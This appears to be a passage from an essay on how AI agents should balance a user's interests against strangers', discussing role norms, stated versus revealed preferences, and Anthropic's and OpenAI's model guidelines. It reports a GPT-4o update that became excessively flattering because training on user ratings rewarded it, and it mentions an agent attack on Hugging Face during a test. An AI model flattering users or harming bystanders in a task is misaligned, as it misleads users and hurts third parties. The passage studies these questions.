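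In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system serving one person in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. On their view, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of an assistant rather than try to satisfy one individual's preferences or represent the whole of human morality.

They also argue that developers already do this to some extent. Many language models learn from human feedback, in which paid raters compare pairs of answers. The raters apply criteria suited to the task rather than choosing the answer they would personally like to receive, so the model learns the standards for that kind of answer, even though researchers usually describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

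The role-based approach explains why people might judge the two delivery cases differently even though the amounts are the same. A good human buyer bargains hard and takes the last box of tiles, but doesn't block other people's vans to save a client £10 or give the client's money away. These standards also cover who owns what and what the client has authorised, which a weight leaves out.

Role norms don't answer every question, however. A norm against causing trouble doesn't specify whether an agent should spend £10, £50 or £500 of its user's money to avoid it, so the agent still needs something like a weight on other people's interests. Some roles also have poor standards. If debt collectors commonly frighten people, an artificial debt collector shouldn't copy them. And people developed these norms for human assistants, and have had little time to develop norms for assistants that can visit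 a website a million times an hour.

#### Are stated norms cheap talk?

People rate an equal split as the most appropriate choice in a dictator game, then keep most of the money. A sceptic will say that such stated norms are cheap talk, a game theory term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff, and ask why an agent should take the ratings more seriously than the people who gave them.

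A norm describes what people think they should do, which can differ from what they do. People break promises and still think they should keep them, and nobody concludes that the norm is to keep promises 80% of the time. People also give up money to follow norms, around $5 for dictators in the dictator game, by Krupka and Weber's estimate. That isn't enough to make everyone share equally, but it shows that norms affect what people do as well as what they say.

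An agent may also lack whatever keeps people from following the norms they endorse. A person who approves of sharing can still be tempted to keep the ten dollars in their hand. If the agent isn't tempted, designers could use it to do what people sincerely approve of but fail to do.

The user can still be tempted, however, and it is the user who pays for the other delivery slot. The sceptic's objection is strongest here, because someone who says in a survey that an agent should spare the van driver gives up nothing. Researchers could give the answer consequences by asking participants to choose an agent's policy, then drawing lots for who will be the user and who will be the stranger, and paying both according to that policy. Participants would then have their own money at stake when they chose a norm, but wouldn't know which role they would have.

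Developers may also make promises they don't keep. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of whether models follow their makers' published guidelines, finds significant gaps. In one example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's guidelines discouraged. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

This is a small case of revealed preferences overriding a stated norm. Users rewarded flattery, so the model learned it despite the guidelines. Training on users' ratings may likewise reduce the weight an agent gives to strangers, even if the developer has promised to protect them, because a user who saves £10 can give the agent a thumbs-up but the van driver can't rate it.

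### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies' guidelines suggest how a model should approach the delivery case. Anthropic wants Claude to benefit the world as well as the people it works for. When a principal's wishes conflict with third parties' wellbeing, Claude should act in the most beneficial way, like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

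The instruction to choose the most beneficial action and the comparison with a contractor imply slightly different behaviour. Following the instruction means adding up gains and losses, as an agent with a weight of 1 would. A contractor who respects a safety code doesn't compare the client's savings with the neighbours' risk each time, but meets the minimum the code sets and otherwise works for the client.

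Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for harm that nobody asked it to do. It considers a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to do with its help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is worse than one who teaches a class that a burglar attends. If the user only asked for a cheap delivery, Claude should be especially reluctant to block the van, because it would be causing the harm directly and without instruction. But Anthropic also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, so it wouldn't want Claude to refuse every delivery that might inconvenience somebody.

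OpenAI has been more wary of giving its models moral aims of their own. In March 2026 it stated that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. The 2025 version of its guidelines barred the model from acting as an enforcer of morality. The model had to agree with the user in advance on acceptable side effects, including how much money to spend, and could never break that agreement, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. An agent that followed these rules would not pay for a stranger's parcel unless the user had approved it. But it would have some reason to avoid the van, since OpenAI also told the model to favour methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users.

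OpenAI published its current guidelines on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidelines now have five core values, two of which, minimising harm and care, concern bystanders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This brings OpenAI closer to the role-based approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

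The same update moved the rule on side effects from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can override it explicitly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. Part of the rule remains at root level. The model must treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. That requirement would be directly relevant to cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

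The companies' approaches would probably lead to similar choices in the two delivery cases if the user had only asked for a cheap delivery. They could differ if the user knew about the van and told the agent to book the slot anyway. Anthropic would have Claude weigh the harm again, but more leniently because the user had asked for that slot. Under OpenAI's approach, the user's explicit instruction would normally override the default on side effects, unless causing the harm broke the law or another fixed rule.

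Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat less when they have to spell out what they want, so even a rule that users can override may give strangers some protection. A user who would accept a cheap delivery without asking questions might hesitate to type that the lorry should block someone's van.
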